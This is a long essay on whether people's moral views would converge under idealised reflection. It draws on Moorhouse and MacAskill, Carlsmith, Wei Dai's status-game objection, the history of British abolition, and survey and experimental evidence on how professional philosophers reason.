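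Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that realism could lead to convergence in some ways. People might start to want the good *de dicto* as they reflected. Or a view the paper calls meta-ethical hedonism might be true, on which goodness is a quality of experiences that we are directly aware of when we have them. People who tried a better experience would then tend to believe that it was good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if realism is true than if it isn't, and their argument about motivation is better grounds for doubting convergence than for being confident it won't happen.

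### If what is good depends on us

The simplest subjectivist thinks that one outcome is better than another if she prefers it. For her, accurate convergence would mean that everybody else came to share her present preferences. That is unlikely, and people's preferences conflict, so they couldn't all get this at once. For example, each of us minds our own starvation much more than somebody else's.

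A more sophisticated subjectivist cares about what she would prefer after some idealising procedure. But subjectivists have no neutral way to choose a procedure, so different people will probably use different ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then argue that moral views contain too many free parameters for these procedures to lead to the same result. Suppose Nora and Felix both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain. Even with this much agreement, they still have to decide exactly what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best.

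Nora might think the best experience is like being absorbed in music, while Felix might think it is like the moment of solving a hard problem. Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that pleasures as different as these have no distinctive quality in common. If subjectivism is true, there is no further fact about which is better. Nora and Felix would fill their galaxies with different things if they were given one each.

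People who aren't utilitarians have even more to settle, including whether anything matters apart from well-being, how to weigh one good against another, and exactly how quickly additional amounts of a good decline in value. The idealising procedure also leaves choices open, such as how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with strong intuitions, and how far people should let reflection take them from their starting views.

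Someone might object that everyone prefers experiences that attract them to ones that repel them, so people could agree to produce whatever attracts most strongly. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that many people value experiences that don't attract them at the time, such as hard exercise. Other people have told them that, after reflecting, they would want people like themselves to get what they want too. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a six-year-old's certainty that she and her classmate will be best friends forever, because after so much reflection, both the person making the prediction and those now like them may be almost unrecognisable.

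People might choose similar answers even when many are possible. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but if you ask people to pick one, most will choose a small one. Having similar minds could narrow the range of people's moral views in the same way, although it would be less likely to lead everyone to exactly the same view. Nora and Felix's disagreement also matters much less if Felix thinks her favourite experience is 95% as good as his.

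Metaethics and convergence are less closely connected than the dilemma suggests. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that a realist and an anti-realist could make the same prediction about how far people would agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill tell readers who find realism confused to ask instead whether minds with very different starting points would converge, or only minds that started close together.

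MacAskill and Moorhouse think the common view that humans would converge with each other, but not with aliens or AIs, is less plausible than it seems. They expect either that something about the world would lead many kinds of minds to converge or that hardly any minds would, because shared human preferences aren't specific enough to lead everyone to one narrow target. Yudkowsky's hope for CEV falls between these possibilities. But he only needed people to agree on enough for the AI to act, and human minds may well be similar enough for that.

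### When close agreement is not enough

In Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander explains how people can agree about almost everything and then disagree sharply about what is best. He first notes that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, Scandinavian countries rank happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank happiest when people report how much positive emotion they feel.

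A child might learn the word "happy" from two examples, a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. She could take it to mean that someone rates his life highly or that he often feels good, since both meanings fit the examples. She would notice the difference only when she had to say whether Finns, who rate their lives more highly, are happier than Costa Ricans, who feel more positive emotion. Alexander thinks we learn morality in this way too, and that this is why moral views disagree only when we imagine people powerful enough to remake the world.

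Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, applies Yudkowsky's argument about AI to other people. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI with slightly wrong values could produce a future with almost no value, even if its values matched ours in ordinary cases. His example was a future in which nobody gets bored, so people repeat one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith has friends who might approve of something like that. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, then from Yudkowsky's point of view these friends are little better than a paperclip-maximizing AI.

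Carlsmith's other example compares classical utilitarians with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, but the classical utilitarians' ideal is a universe full of bliss, while the negative utilitarians' ideal is an empty one. Carlsmith calls the claim that all these people would come to agree on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

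Carlsmith doesn't accept the bleak conclusion either. If tiny differences in values were enough to ruin the future, you couldn't even trust yourself, because falling in love or having indigestion might change your values slightly. You would have to become dictator before that happened. Carlsmith thinks that lots of people would create a future much better than one full of paperclips.

Suppose Nora and Felix each score a million possible futures. Each person's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.9, so they agree very closely. Nora's favourite will score about 4.9 standard deviations above her average. Felix's score for it will be about 0.9 times as high, or 4.4 standard deviations above his average, compared with 4.9 for his own favourite. He would prefer only about half a dozen of the million futures to Nora's choice. How much he loses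 if he gets her choice instead of his own depends on how value rises with the score. If value is proportional to the score, he loses only a tenth.

Now suppose each extra standard deviation makes a future ten times as valuable. The gap between 4.4 and 4.9 is about half a standard deviation, so Felix typically gets only about a third of the value of his favourite, even though he and Nora disagree exactly as much as before. The table shows how much he gets on other assumptions, based on the average gap between the scores, and how this changes if they choose from a trillion futures.

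| How value grows with the score | Felix's share, from a million futures | Felix's share, from a trillion futures |
|---|---|---|
| In step with the score | 90% | 90% |
| Doubles with each standard deviation | 71% | 61% |
| Tenfold with each standard deviation | 33% | 19% |
| A hundredfold with each standard deviation | 11% | 4% |

Even with a high correlation, whether Felix should worry about letting Nora choose depends on how much better he thinks the very best futures are than excellent ones. If the difference is large, it also depends on how many futures she can choose from. Felix does much worse when they agree less. With a correlation of 0.5 and value growing tenfold, he would get less than half of one per cent of the value of his best future.

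Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the vast majority of experiences to have less than half the value of the best ones for the same resources, which is why they worry so much about small disagreements. But someone who mainly wants his friends and family to live well, and the rest of the future not to be terrible, would be content with a wide range of futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that most people today may not have preferences precise enough to put numbers on. If so, it isn't clear what it would mean for those people to lose a third or nine tenths of the possible value.

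The table could also be too optimistic. Alexander doubts his own comparison with strength, because a man with an exceptional grip still has fairly strong arms, while a universe converted into blissful nervous tissue would be an abomination to a religious believer. Nora's favourite future could be one of the worst for Felix, even if they agreed about every ordinary case. The calculation practically rules this out because it uses the same correlation everywhere. One of Alexander's readers suggested pursuing only things that several moral views agree are good, which would avoid the problem if those in power were willing to stop there.

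### What could bring people together

Like Yudkowsky and Parfit, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because one expects relatives to put pressure on the old and ill and the other doesn't. If most disagreements are like this, learning more should bring people closer, at least at first. But a little information can do the opposite, as it did for the egg buyers in Lusk's experiment, who came to differ more after reading about cages.

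As people around the world increasingly go to similar schools and watch the same films, they may also begin their reflection from more similar starting points. And some disagreements may disappear once people no longer have anything to lose by agreeing. If meat grown without animals became cheaper than chicken, people who had stopped eating chicken to save money might find it much easier to admit that the old farms were cruel.

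Careful people might also treat one another's convictions as evidence. If Nora learned that a thousand people had reflected as well as she had and reached different views, she might give her own view little weight and act on some average of them all. If everyone did this, they could act alike even though their intuitions still differed. Averaging makes sense if there is a moral truth they are all trying to find. If there isn't, it is less clear why Felix's intuitions should be evidence about what is good by Nora's standard.

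People might also agree at a more abstract level. Someone who wants to fill a valley with cathedrals and someone who wants to leave it wild might both want people to live among beautiful things. More general descriptions leave out more of the details people disagree about, so it is easier to find one that everyone accepts. But that agreement doesn't settle what happens to the valley. If there are two valleys and neither person minds what the other does, their general agreement is useful, because they can accept a rule that lets each of them choose. If one of them can't accept building in any valley, they are no closer to a decision. Nora and Felix had already agreed on a fairly abstract goal, the greatest total of pleasure, but that didn't settle what to do with the galaxies.

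In April 2026, Tremlett invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to question Moorhouse about the essays (*Better Futures Highlight Week*). In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described several views that make the argument less worrying and called them "not totally doomed". You might trust the processes that guide the future to find what is ultimately valuable, or to come close to what you would want after reflecting. You might also mostly want your own part of the universe to go well and nothing morally repugnant to happen elsewhere. He also warned against thinking of a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as empty, because it could still be far better than the present world and all the joy in it would be real.

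One reader questioned the essays' recurring comparison of reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and suggested improving the ship so that it reliably moves towards better ones. The reader asked why we should steer for the island when Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that we will reach it.

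Improving the world step by step would take much less agreement than choosing an ideal future to aim for, because people would only have to agree on which nearby changes are better. But they may eventually reach a point where one group's improvement prevents another's. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse gives a possible example in which some people think a great future must remain recognisably human in its values, while others think it must be radically different and perhaps belong to other kinds of beings. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AI, but they may disagree profoundly about what should happen after that.

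## Wei Dai's objection: few people reason their way to a morality

Wei Dai doubts that most people would reflect carefully at all, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that careful reflection would lead people to agree. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, set out his objection in a short essay, *Morality is Scary* (2021). He also discusses how status affects moral decisions in an interview with Moorhouse, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

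People who write about extrapolated preferences tend to picture someone who suspects she is confused about morality and wants to reason her way out of it. Dai thinks this describes moral philosophers and these writers well, but hardly anyone else.

### Morality as a contest for status

For everyone else, Dai relies on Will Storr's book *The Status Game* (2021). Storr thinks people earn the esteem of their group by displaying whatever virtues it admires. Evolution gave us only a few vague instructions, such as to appear virtuous and to favour our own group, and each culture fills in the details differently. Its members experience those details as facts about right and wrong.

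Suppose a congregation admires people who fast, and each member wants to fast one day a month more than the average. In January everyone fasts for one day. In February they all fast for two, which raises the average, so in March they fast for three. By December they are fasting for twelve days a month, although nobody has come across a new reason to fast. If the congregation had admired people who cook for the sick, the same competition would have led its members to cook more each month instead.

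Dai complains that most moral change seems to work like this, with status contests amplifying more or less random parts of what people value. Extrapolation might continue the process. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, Ruth would become more the person she wishes she were, but she got her idea of that person from her congregation. She would also grow up further together with the people she is competing against. Yudkowsky's test for unpredictable preferences would miss this problem if the congregation ended up fasting heavily in every run. Part of Dai is more frightened of many futures in which people build AI that does what they want than of one in which a machine wipes out life.

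But extrapolation could also weaken the contest for status. Dai has remarked that people hate to admit they hold a moral view for status. Ruth believes she fasts for God. If she learned she mostly fasted to be admired, she might be ashamed and stop, much as Fred would give up his plan to kill Steve if he hated less. It is hard to say how much of the rest of her morality she would also give up. Dai doubts that people could care much less about status, and he isn't sure that would be good, because he thinks concern for status does a lot to hold morality and society together.

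The evidence that status explains most people's morality is fairly thin. Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. But people who donate a kidney usually give it to a relative or a friend, who almost always knows who the donor is. Storr also attributes the pleasure of doing good in private to status, because he thinks we enjoy the approval of an imaginary audience. If that is enough, almost no behaviour could count against the theory. One reader complained to Dai that people who explain things by status rarely define it. Another pointed out that groups can become extreme for other reasons. For example, if moderate members leave, the average member becomes more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind.

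Dai concedes that he has no good explanation of why anyone tries to be impartial, since evolution should have given us morality to help us compete locally. He suspects philosophy has something to do with it. He has also suggested building and testing an explicit model of how status and philosophy drive moral movements.

Dai applies the theory to himself too. On LessWrong, the internet forum where he has spent much of his adult life, people gain status by showing that others have not been careful or sceptical enough. He thinks he was lucky to end up there, but admits that to outsiders this contest must look as absurd as any other. A belief that comes out of a contest for status can still be well founded if the group happens to reward good reasoning. But Ruth also thinks she was lucky in her congregation, so thinking you were lucky in your group does not show that it rewards good reasoning.

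### Someone who will reflect only within her faith

Moorhouse and MacAskill, in an essay for Forethought, mention people who would act on the results of reflection only if it took some starting belief for granted, such as a religion, environmentalism, or the overriding importance of human beings. A religious person, for example, might want to understand scripture better and to know what God wants her to do with her money, but refuse to consider whether God exists because she sees the suggestion as a temptation. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such people to politicians, who choose advisers that share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong.

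An idealising procedure could make Ruth reflect on everything anyway. After a million years, she might have become an atheist with no interest in the questions she cares about now. The present Ruth would see this person as a stranger. Hearing the future Ruth's reasons might not help, since an argument that persuades someone after a million years of reflection may not persuade them in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine trying to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy is important.

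The procedure could instead use the kind of reflection Ruth would choose. Her faith would then survive, but only because the procedure excluded anything that might threaten it. If everyone reflected in the way they would choose, Ruth would still disagree with her Hindu and atheist neighbours, and nobody would have learned whether open-minded people would converge.

It isn't even clear that a procedure could respect Ruth's limits while correcting her factual mistakes. Whether God exists is a factual question. If he doesn't, giving Ruth all the relevant facts, usually the least controversial kind of improvement, would destroy the belief she wanted to protect. If he does, the facts would do the same to her atheist neighbour's belief. To stay within the limits each of them would accept, the procedure would have to leave at least one of them ignorant of something that matters enormously to both.

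Another option is to defer to the few people who are willing and able to reflect on everything. Dai thinks the vast majority of people lack both the mental ability and the philosophical tradition they would need to reflect well on their values. If he is right, this option would let a small minority decide for everyone. Its members might disagree with each other, as professional philosophers often do, and having so much power could easily turn their discussions into another contest. One commenter suggested forming twenty groups of philosophers, choosing one at random, and acting on its conclusions only after thirty years. That might keep the philosophers honest, but Ruth would still have to live by the conclusions of people she hadn't chosen. Giving reflective people extra weight instead of the whole decision would weaken this objection but not remove it.

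Dai would rather put the choice off. He thinks the firmest conclusion of careful philosophy so far is that we are very far from knowing what we should value. Until people know more, he wants them to concentrate on keeping their options open, above all by not going extinct. Ruth could accept much of this, since it doesn't require her to give up any of her beliefs. It would be harder if she thought that people who died without her faith were lost forever, because then every year of waiting would be a catastrophe. And if people like Ruth never want to reflect more openly, someone will still have to make the choice later.

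### The birthday present

An example in Forethought's essay makes it easier to sympathise with Ruth, who may seem to be just afraid of finding out that she is wrong. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present. You suspect that after countless years of sincere moral reflection, you would want to spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify caring more about your partner than about anyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether you would do what your reflective self recommends.

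Most of us would buy the present, and I don't think this has to be irrational. Most people's love for their partner never depended on an argument, so they have little reason to withdraw it when an argument fails.

Losing the ability to justify an attachment is also different from discovering that it was a mistake. A million years of abstract thought might have improved your judgement, or it might have gradually destroyed your capacity to love one person in particular, and you can't tell now which would happen.

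You might even accept that your reflective self is right about morality and still prefer to buy the present, as Ana preferred to help her brother.

But a slaveholder could say much the same. He might suspect that after long reflection he would free the people he had enslaved, and still decline to listen to a self so unlike him. His refusal is much worse than yours because it harms the people he enslaves, who have a claim to freedom that strangers don't obviously have to your partner's birthday money. But he may not share that moral judgement. If the designer of an idealising procedure lets people overrule their reflective selves about presents but not about slaves, the designer has already taken a moral position.

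### Is more philosophy the answer?

Dai thinks careful philosophical reasoning is the only true form of moral progress, because he doesn't see how else we could know that a moral change was for the better. The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed with him in a long exchange of comments. Ngo pointed out that intellectuals and other elites have often been the keenest believers in ideologies such as communism, while more ordinary people went along with them less seriously. He thought the world might be better off with less philosophy. He compared philosophy to asteroid-deflection technology, whose risks may outweigh its benefits, presumably because anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it.

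Dai answered that Ngo was confusing careful reasoning with the hand-waving that has passed for philosophy in most times and places. He accepted that a little philosophy can leave people worse off than none, and said he doesn't push random people into it. Ngo suspected that Dai's argument relied too heavily on the word "careful". They agreed that even Yudkowsky had not been careful enough about his own plans, so it wasn't obvious who had been. As with Parfit's distorting influences, Dai's claim becomes empty if we call reasoning careful only when we like its conclusion.

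Ngo then asked for examples from history. Dai blamed careless reasoning for social Darwinism and for revolutions such as Sun Yat-sen's, which tried to turn China from a monarchy into a republic almost overnight. He credited philosophers with spreading the idea of the naturalistic fallacy, which he thinks has tempered a lot of bad moral philosophy, and with making AI researchers aware that values are complex and uncertain, so that few now propose to build the one true morality into a machine. In both of his good examples, philosophy made people less certain, which is useful but doesn't show that careful reasoning would bring many people to the same moral view.

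Ngo has more faith in rules of thumb that seem to work well for many different reasons. He noted that Dai's wish to keep options open leads to much the same priorities as classical liberalism, including free speech, democracy and resistance to conquerors. He didn't think this was a coincidence. If he is right, people can converge on some important rules without much reflection. Dai thought calling this convergence was a stretch, because he also wants people to base their morality on careful reasoning, which liberals don't require. Still, two people can have good reasons to agree about free speech even if they disagree about philosophy.

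### Starting from evolution instead

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes an alternative to CEV that would rely much less on anyone's philosophy. It starts from evolutionary moral psychology, the branch of biology that studies social animals' moral intuitions about how members of a group should treat each other. It describes these intuitions as equilibria that evolved together. For example, suppose the members of a band share their meat, except with anyone who hoards. A hoarder eats well once and then goes hungry, so the habit of sharing and the resentment of hoarders sustain each other.

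This is attractive in Ruth's case because she and her atheist neighbour have inherited much the same intuitions about sharing and cheating, and we can find out what those intuitions are without settling their argument about God.

But evolution also gave us the tendencies that worried Dai, the wish to look virtuous and the habit of favouring our own group. Biologists can explain why we have all these tendencies but not which ones we should act on, and assuming that we should follow a tendency because it evolved is the naturalistic fallacy. Shared intuitions also leave many moral questions unsettled, since some people have owned slaves and others have campaigned to free them with essentially the same evolved psychology.

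### What ended the British slave trade?

Dai's examples don't include abolition, which many people would name first as a case of moral progress. It is a good test of his view. If most people get their morality from contests for status, we would expect good arguments against slavery to have had little effect for a long time, and public opinion to have shifted once opposing slavery earned people respect.

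The arguments against slavery came early. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their Quaker meeting a protest against slavery, citing the rule that we should treat others as we want to be treated. The higher meetings declined to take a position. In 1738, Benjamin Lay interrupted a Quaker gathering by running a sword through a hollowed-out book filled with red juice, to show his fellow Quakers what they were doing by keeping slaves. They disowned him. The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did not act against members who bought and sold slaves until 1758, and London's Quakers began to expel slave traders three years later. By then philosophers had also argued against slavery. Montesquieu had ridiculed the usual excuses for it in 1748, and Francis Hutcheson had argued, in a book published in 1755, that nothing could turn a rational being into a piece of goods without rights.

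The British public showed little opposition to the slave trade until the late 1780s. In 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against it. By the end of that year, more than 10,000 people in Manchester, about a fifth of the town, had signed a petition against the trade. In 1792, Parliament received 519 petitions with roughly 390,000 signatures. It abolished the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire.

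About a century separated the Germantown protest from the Manchester petition, much as Dai would expect. But most people in Britain had never heard of the protest or read Hutcheson, so we can learn little from the delay about how they would have responded if they had.

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that honour succeeded where argument had failed in ending duelling, foot-binding in China and Atlantic slavery. In each case, he finds, people had known the main arguments against the practice long before they gave it up. They gave it up when their sense of what entitled them to respect changed. Many Britons came to feel that the slave trade disgraced their country. Manual workers also had reason to resent a system that treated their kind of labour as fit only for slaves.

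Some details fit Dai's view even better. Josiah Wedgwood's pottery produced a medallion of a kneeling man in chains, and women wore it in bracelets and hairpins. Thomas Clarkson, a leading campaigner, was pleased to see fashion promoting justice for once.

However, honour isn't quite the same as winning a contest for status. A weaver can want people to respect manual labour without wanting to be more admired than other weavers. People also feel that a practice disgraces their country only if they already think there is something wrong with it. Appiah's account therefore explains how a belief became a mass movement better than it explains where the belief came from.

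Historians disagree about how much argument contributed to abolition. Roger Anstey, in *The Atlantic Slave Trade and British Abolition* (1975), gives it a large role. He thought changes in philosophy and theology had left educated people, at least those who made no money from slavery, without a respectable defence of it by the 1780s. But he also showed how much the campaigners owed to tactics. In 1806, they got Parliament to ban much of the trade by presenting the measure as a way to hurt Britain's enemies in the war with France.

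Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) puts more weight on circumstances. Plenty of people in Britain disliked slavery before the American Revolution, but few did anything about it. During the conflict, Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy over slavery, and afterwards opposing the slave trade became a way for Britons to show that their empire deserved respect. Brown thinks the abolition campaign might not have happened when it did, or perhaps at all, if the colonies had not rebelled. His explanation supports Dai's objection a good deal, since the arguments were much the same before and after the war.

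Others have offered economic explanations. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up the slave trade as the West Indian economy declined. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade was still valuable and growing when Parliament abolished it. Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain, especially through their successful revolution in Haiti and a large revolt in Jamaica shortly before the 1833 act.

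Dai's view explains the people who started the campaign against slavery least well. Lay lost his standing among Quakers by attacking slavery, so he can't have done it for their esteem, unless we again suppose that he wanted the approval of an imaginary audience. Fashion also doesn't fully explain the public's support. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar, many of them at home, where few would notice. Unlike most Californians who voted against cages, they changed what they bought. Some had learned how tightly the traders packed people into their ships, and such facts would presumably still have moved them after more reflection.

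The Quakers' history also suggests that Ruth's views could change a great deal even if she reflected only within her faith. Lay and the Germantown settlers argued from Christian premises, and eventually other Quakers agreed that they had been doing something terrible. But slaveholders quoted the Bible too, and although Pennsylvania's Quakers had known the golden rule all along, they took seventy years after the Germantown protest to begin disciplining members who traded in slaves.

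## Professional philosophers: whether people who reflect for a living agree

If Dai is right that few people besides moral philosophers try to reason their way to a morality, then philosophers are the closest we have to a sample of people who have reflected at length. Many have spent decades on questions that most people consider only briefly. We can ask whether this has led them to agree, whether it has moved them away from the public's view, and whether it has changed what they do. These are separate questions, since philosophers could all abandon the public's view and still disagree with one another.

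Philosophers are an awkward sample, though. Their opinions may have led them to philosophy rather than resulted from it. They also build their reputations by criticizing each other, and a journal is unlikely to publish a paper that only argues an earlier paper was right. This probably makes them look more divided than reflection alone would. On the other hand, most of those whose opinions we know work in similar departments and have read the same books, which probably makes them look less divided than an equally thoughtful cross-section of humanity. A forty-year career is also short compared with the millions of years of reflection that Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine.

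### What philosophers believe

The best evidence comes from two surveys. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 philosophers from 99 leading departments to take part, and 931 completed the survey (*What Do Philosophers Believe?*, 2013). In 2020, they invited a much broader group of 7,685 people, and 1,785 (23%) took part (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Most respondents work in the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking universities.

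Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, choose more than one, or write in their own. The table gives the main results on ethics from 2020. About 1,100 people answered the last two questions, and more than 1,700 answered each of the others.

| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right? | virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is moral realism true? | yes 62%, no 26% |
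| Should you turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one? | yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should you push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five? | yes 22%, no 56% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | both 48%, only the products 26%, neither 18% |
| Is abortion permissible in the first trimester? | yes 82%, no 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | yes 18%, no 75% |

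Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists think duties can forbid an act even when it would have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The three theories were almost equally popular among respondents, some of whom favoured more than one.

Most philosophers are moral realists, but they disagree about which moral claims are true and even about what kind of fact could make them true. When Bourget and Chalmers asked for a more specific account of morality, 32% favoured the view that moral facts are part of the natural world, while 27% favoured the view that moral facts exist but are not part of it.

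Professional philosophers agree much more about abortion and the death penalty than about the theories meant to settle such questions. Different principles can support the same policy, which fits Alexander's image of trains that share a track before they separate. But practical questions can divide philosophers too. For example, 48% think eating meat is permissible and 45% think it is wrong.

Parfit blamed much moral disagreement on non-moral beliefs, such as beliefs about God. Abortion is a good example, since philosophers who believe in God are much less likely to think it permissible (correlation −0.65). Few of the other disagreements have such an obvious source. Bourget and Chalmers looked for a small set of answers that would predict all the others, and the best ten they found accounted for only 12% of the variation. Even if philosophers agreed about whether God exists, they would probably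 still disagree about most other questions.

Many philosophers wouldn't see this as a failure of reasoning. When Bourget and Chalmers asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, 70% said yes and 19% said no.

### More expertise and more time

If thinking about ethics brings people together, specialists in ethics should agree more than other philosophers. They do agree slightly more on the trolley cases. Leaving out people who gave other answers, Bourget and Chalmers found that 88% of specialists in normative ethics would turn the trolley, compared with 82% of other philosophers, and 24% would push the man, compared with 29%. Deontology was also more popular among these specialists, by 49% to 37%, but about half of them favoured something else. Specialists in applied ethics were about as divided over eating meat as other philosophers, though they leaned the other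 way, with 41% thinking it was fine, compared with 55%.

Even where specialists differ from their colleagues, reflection may not be the reason. Among philosophers of religion, 78% believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Perhaps people become believers by studying the arguments closely, but it is at least as likely that believers are more interested in studying religion. Similarly, someone who already worries about animals has a reason to specialise in applied ethics.

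We can also test whether philosophers have come closer to agreement over time. Some of them answered both surveys, so we can see whether the same people agreed more after eleven more years of reflection. The table, calculated from Bourget and Chalmers's figures, gives the chance that two randomly chosen philosophers who each picked exactly one of the listed answers would disagree.

| Chance of disagreement about | Leading departments, 2009 | Leading departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
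|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right | 66% | 66% | 65% | 66% |
| Moral realism | 44% | 42% | 46% | 44% |
| Whether to turn the trolley | 18% | 26% | 14% | 24% |

With three theories to choose from, the highest possible figure is 67%, which would mean all three were equally popular. Philosophers are almost as divided on this question as they could be, and that did not change over eleven years. They came very slightly closer to agreement on moral realism. Bourget and Chalmers think the small changes among people who answered twice support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. However, the totals would also stay the same if one philosopher switched from deontology to consequentialism and another did the reverse.

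Philosophers also can't have adjusted their views very well in light of what their colleagues think, because they often don't know what their colleagues think. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked them to predict the survey's results, and the predictions were mostly quite inaccurate.

Younger philosophers are more likely than older ones to think that eating animals and animal products is wrong. Older philosophers have had longer to think about it, so if time for reflection were all that mattered, we would expect the opposite. The younger ones may have grown up with different attitudes, or come across the arguments before their habits were fixed.

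### When the order of the cases matters

The growing disagreement about the trolley is probably not a real change of mind. The 2009 survey didn't include the footbridge case, but the 2020 survey did, and it put the questions to different people in different orders. Of those who chose to turn the trolley or not to, 89% would turn it if they answered that question before the footbridge question, almost the same as the 90% at leading departments in 2009. If they had already answered the footbridge question, only 77.5% would. (One table in the paper has these two figures the wrong way round, but the text and a more detailed table make the order clear.)

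The effect came almost entirely from people who refused to push the man. Of those who considered the footbridge first, 33% also refused to turn the trolley, compared with 16% of those who considered it second. Having just refused to kill one person to save five, the first group may have found it harder to approve of doing so by pulling a lever. That reasoning is respectable, but both groups answered both questions, so it should have been equally available to both.

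*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) had already reported this effect in experiments. They compared 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 other academics and 1,389 people in neither group. Participants judged pairs of similar cases, such as the two trolley cases, in an order that varied from person to person. Some pairs tested whether people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Others were about moral luck, as when two drivers are equally careless but only one hits a child. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

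The order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. On this doctrine, it can be permissible to harm someone as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it, which gives a reason to turn the trolley but not to push the man. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people who saw the footbridge first were more likely to judge the two cases alike, which left them with less need for a principle that separates them. This is more worrying for an idealising procedure than an order effect on a single judgement, since a philosopher who adopts a principle because of the order in which she met two examples may then apply it to everything else.

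The effect doesn't seem to come from answering too quickly. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity with the cases and expertise on the issue didn't reduce it either.

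They also tested a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. You can save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People tend to prefer the certain option, but many switch to the gamble if you describe the certain option as letting 400 people die, although the outcomes are the same. The wording influenced philosophers as much as it influenced other academics.

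*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later studies have confirmed the order effects. But expertise may help a little with other biases. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five common biases. The ethicists were prone to some of them but had a slight advantage in some cases.

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) how easily people can lose track of their own moral opinions. They gave 160 members of the public in Sweden a clipboard survey asking how far they agreed with various moral statements. When participants turned the page, a hidden strip of glue pulled away some of the statements and uncovered altered ones beneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed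 that they should be allowed to. The researchers then asked participants to explain some of their answers.

The researchers had reversed two statements for each participant, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the changes. More than half argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said on at least one of the reversed statements. In a similar experiment on political opinions, published in 2018, Strandberg and colleagues found that the false answers shifted people's views for at least a week, and that the shift was larger when people had argued for those answers.

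So people can reason their way into a view that a researcher gave them by a trick. If we extrapolated the preferences of someone in Hall's experiment, the result might depend on whether we started before or after she turned the page. Hall and his colleagues didn't test philosophers, who might be quicker to notice that someone had reversed a position they had defended in print. But training doesn't stop philosophers from being influenced by the order in which they see cases, and they are probably better than most people at finding arguments for whatever they happen to think.

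These results don't show that all moral reflection is this sensitive to order. Most philosophers would turn the trolley whichever case they see first. Bourget and Chalmers also tested nine other pairs of related questions for order effects and found no statistically significant ones. When they checked every pair in the survey, they found only one other strong effect, which could be chance. Most philosophers probably decided long ago whether they are moral realists, and one more question won't change their answer. But we don't know what they would think now if they had read the arguments in a different order as students.

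### Away from the public, but not together

Philosophers differ from the public more on some moral questions than on others. In 2020, 75% of the philosophers surveyed thought capital punishment was impermissible, while Gallup found that 55% of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder. We can't attribute the whole difference to philosophy, because the philosophers came from many countries and professors tend to be more liberal than the public.

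Reflection doesn't seem to have had much effect on philosophers' verdicts about turning the trolley, but it may have had some on their verdicts about pushing the man. Edmond Awad and colleagues put both cases to 70,000 people in 42 countries, and reported in 2020 that about 81% approved of turning the trolley and 51% of pushing the man. Among philosophers who chose one of the two answers, 83% would turn the trolley and 28% would push the man. The comparison is rough because Awad's participants were volunteers on a website who read differently worded cases.

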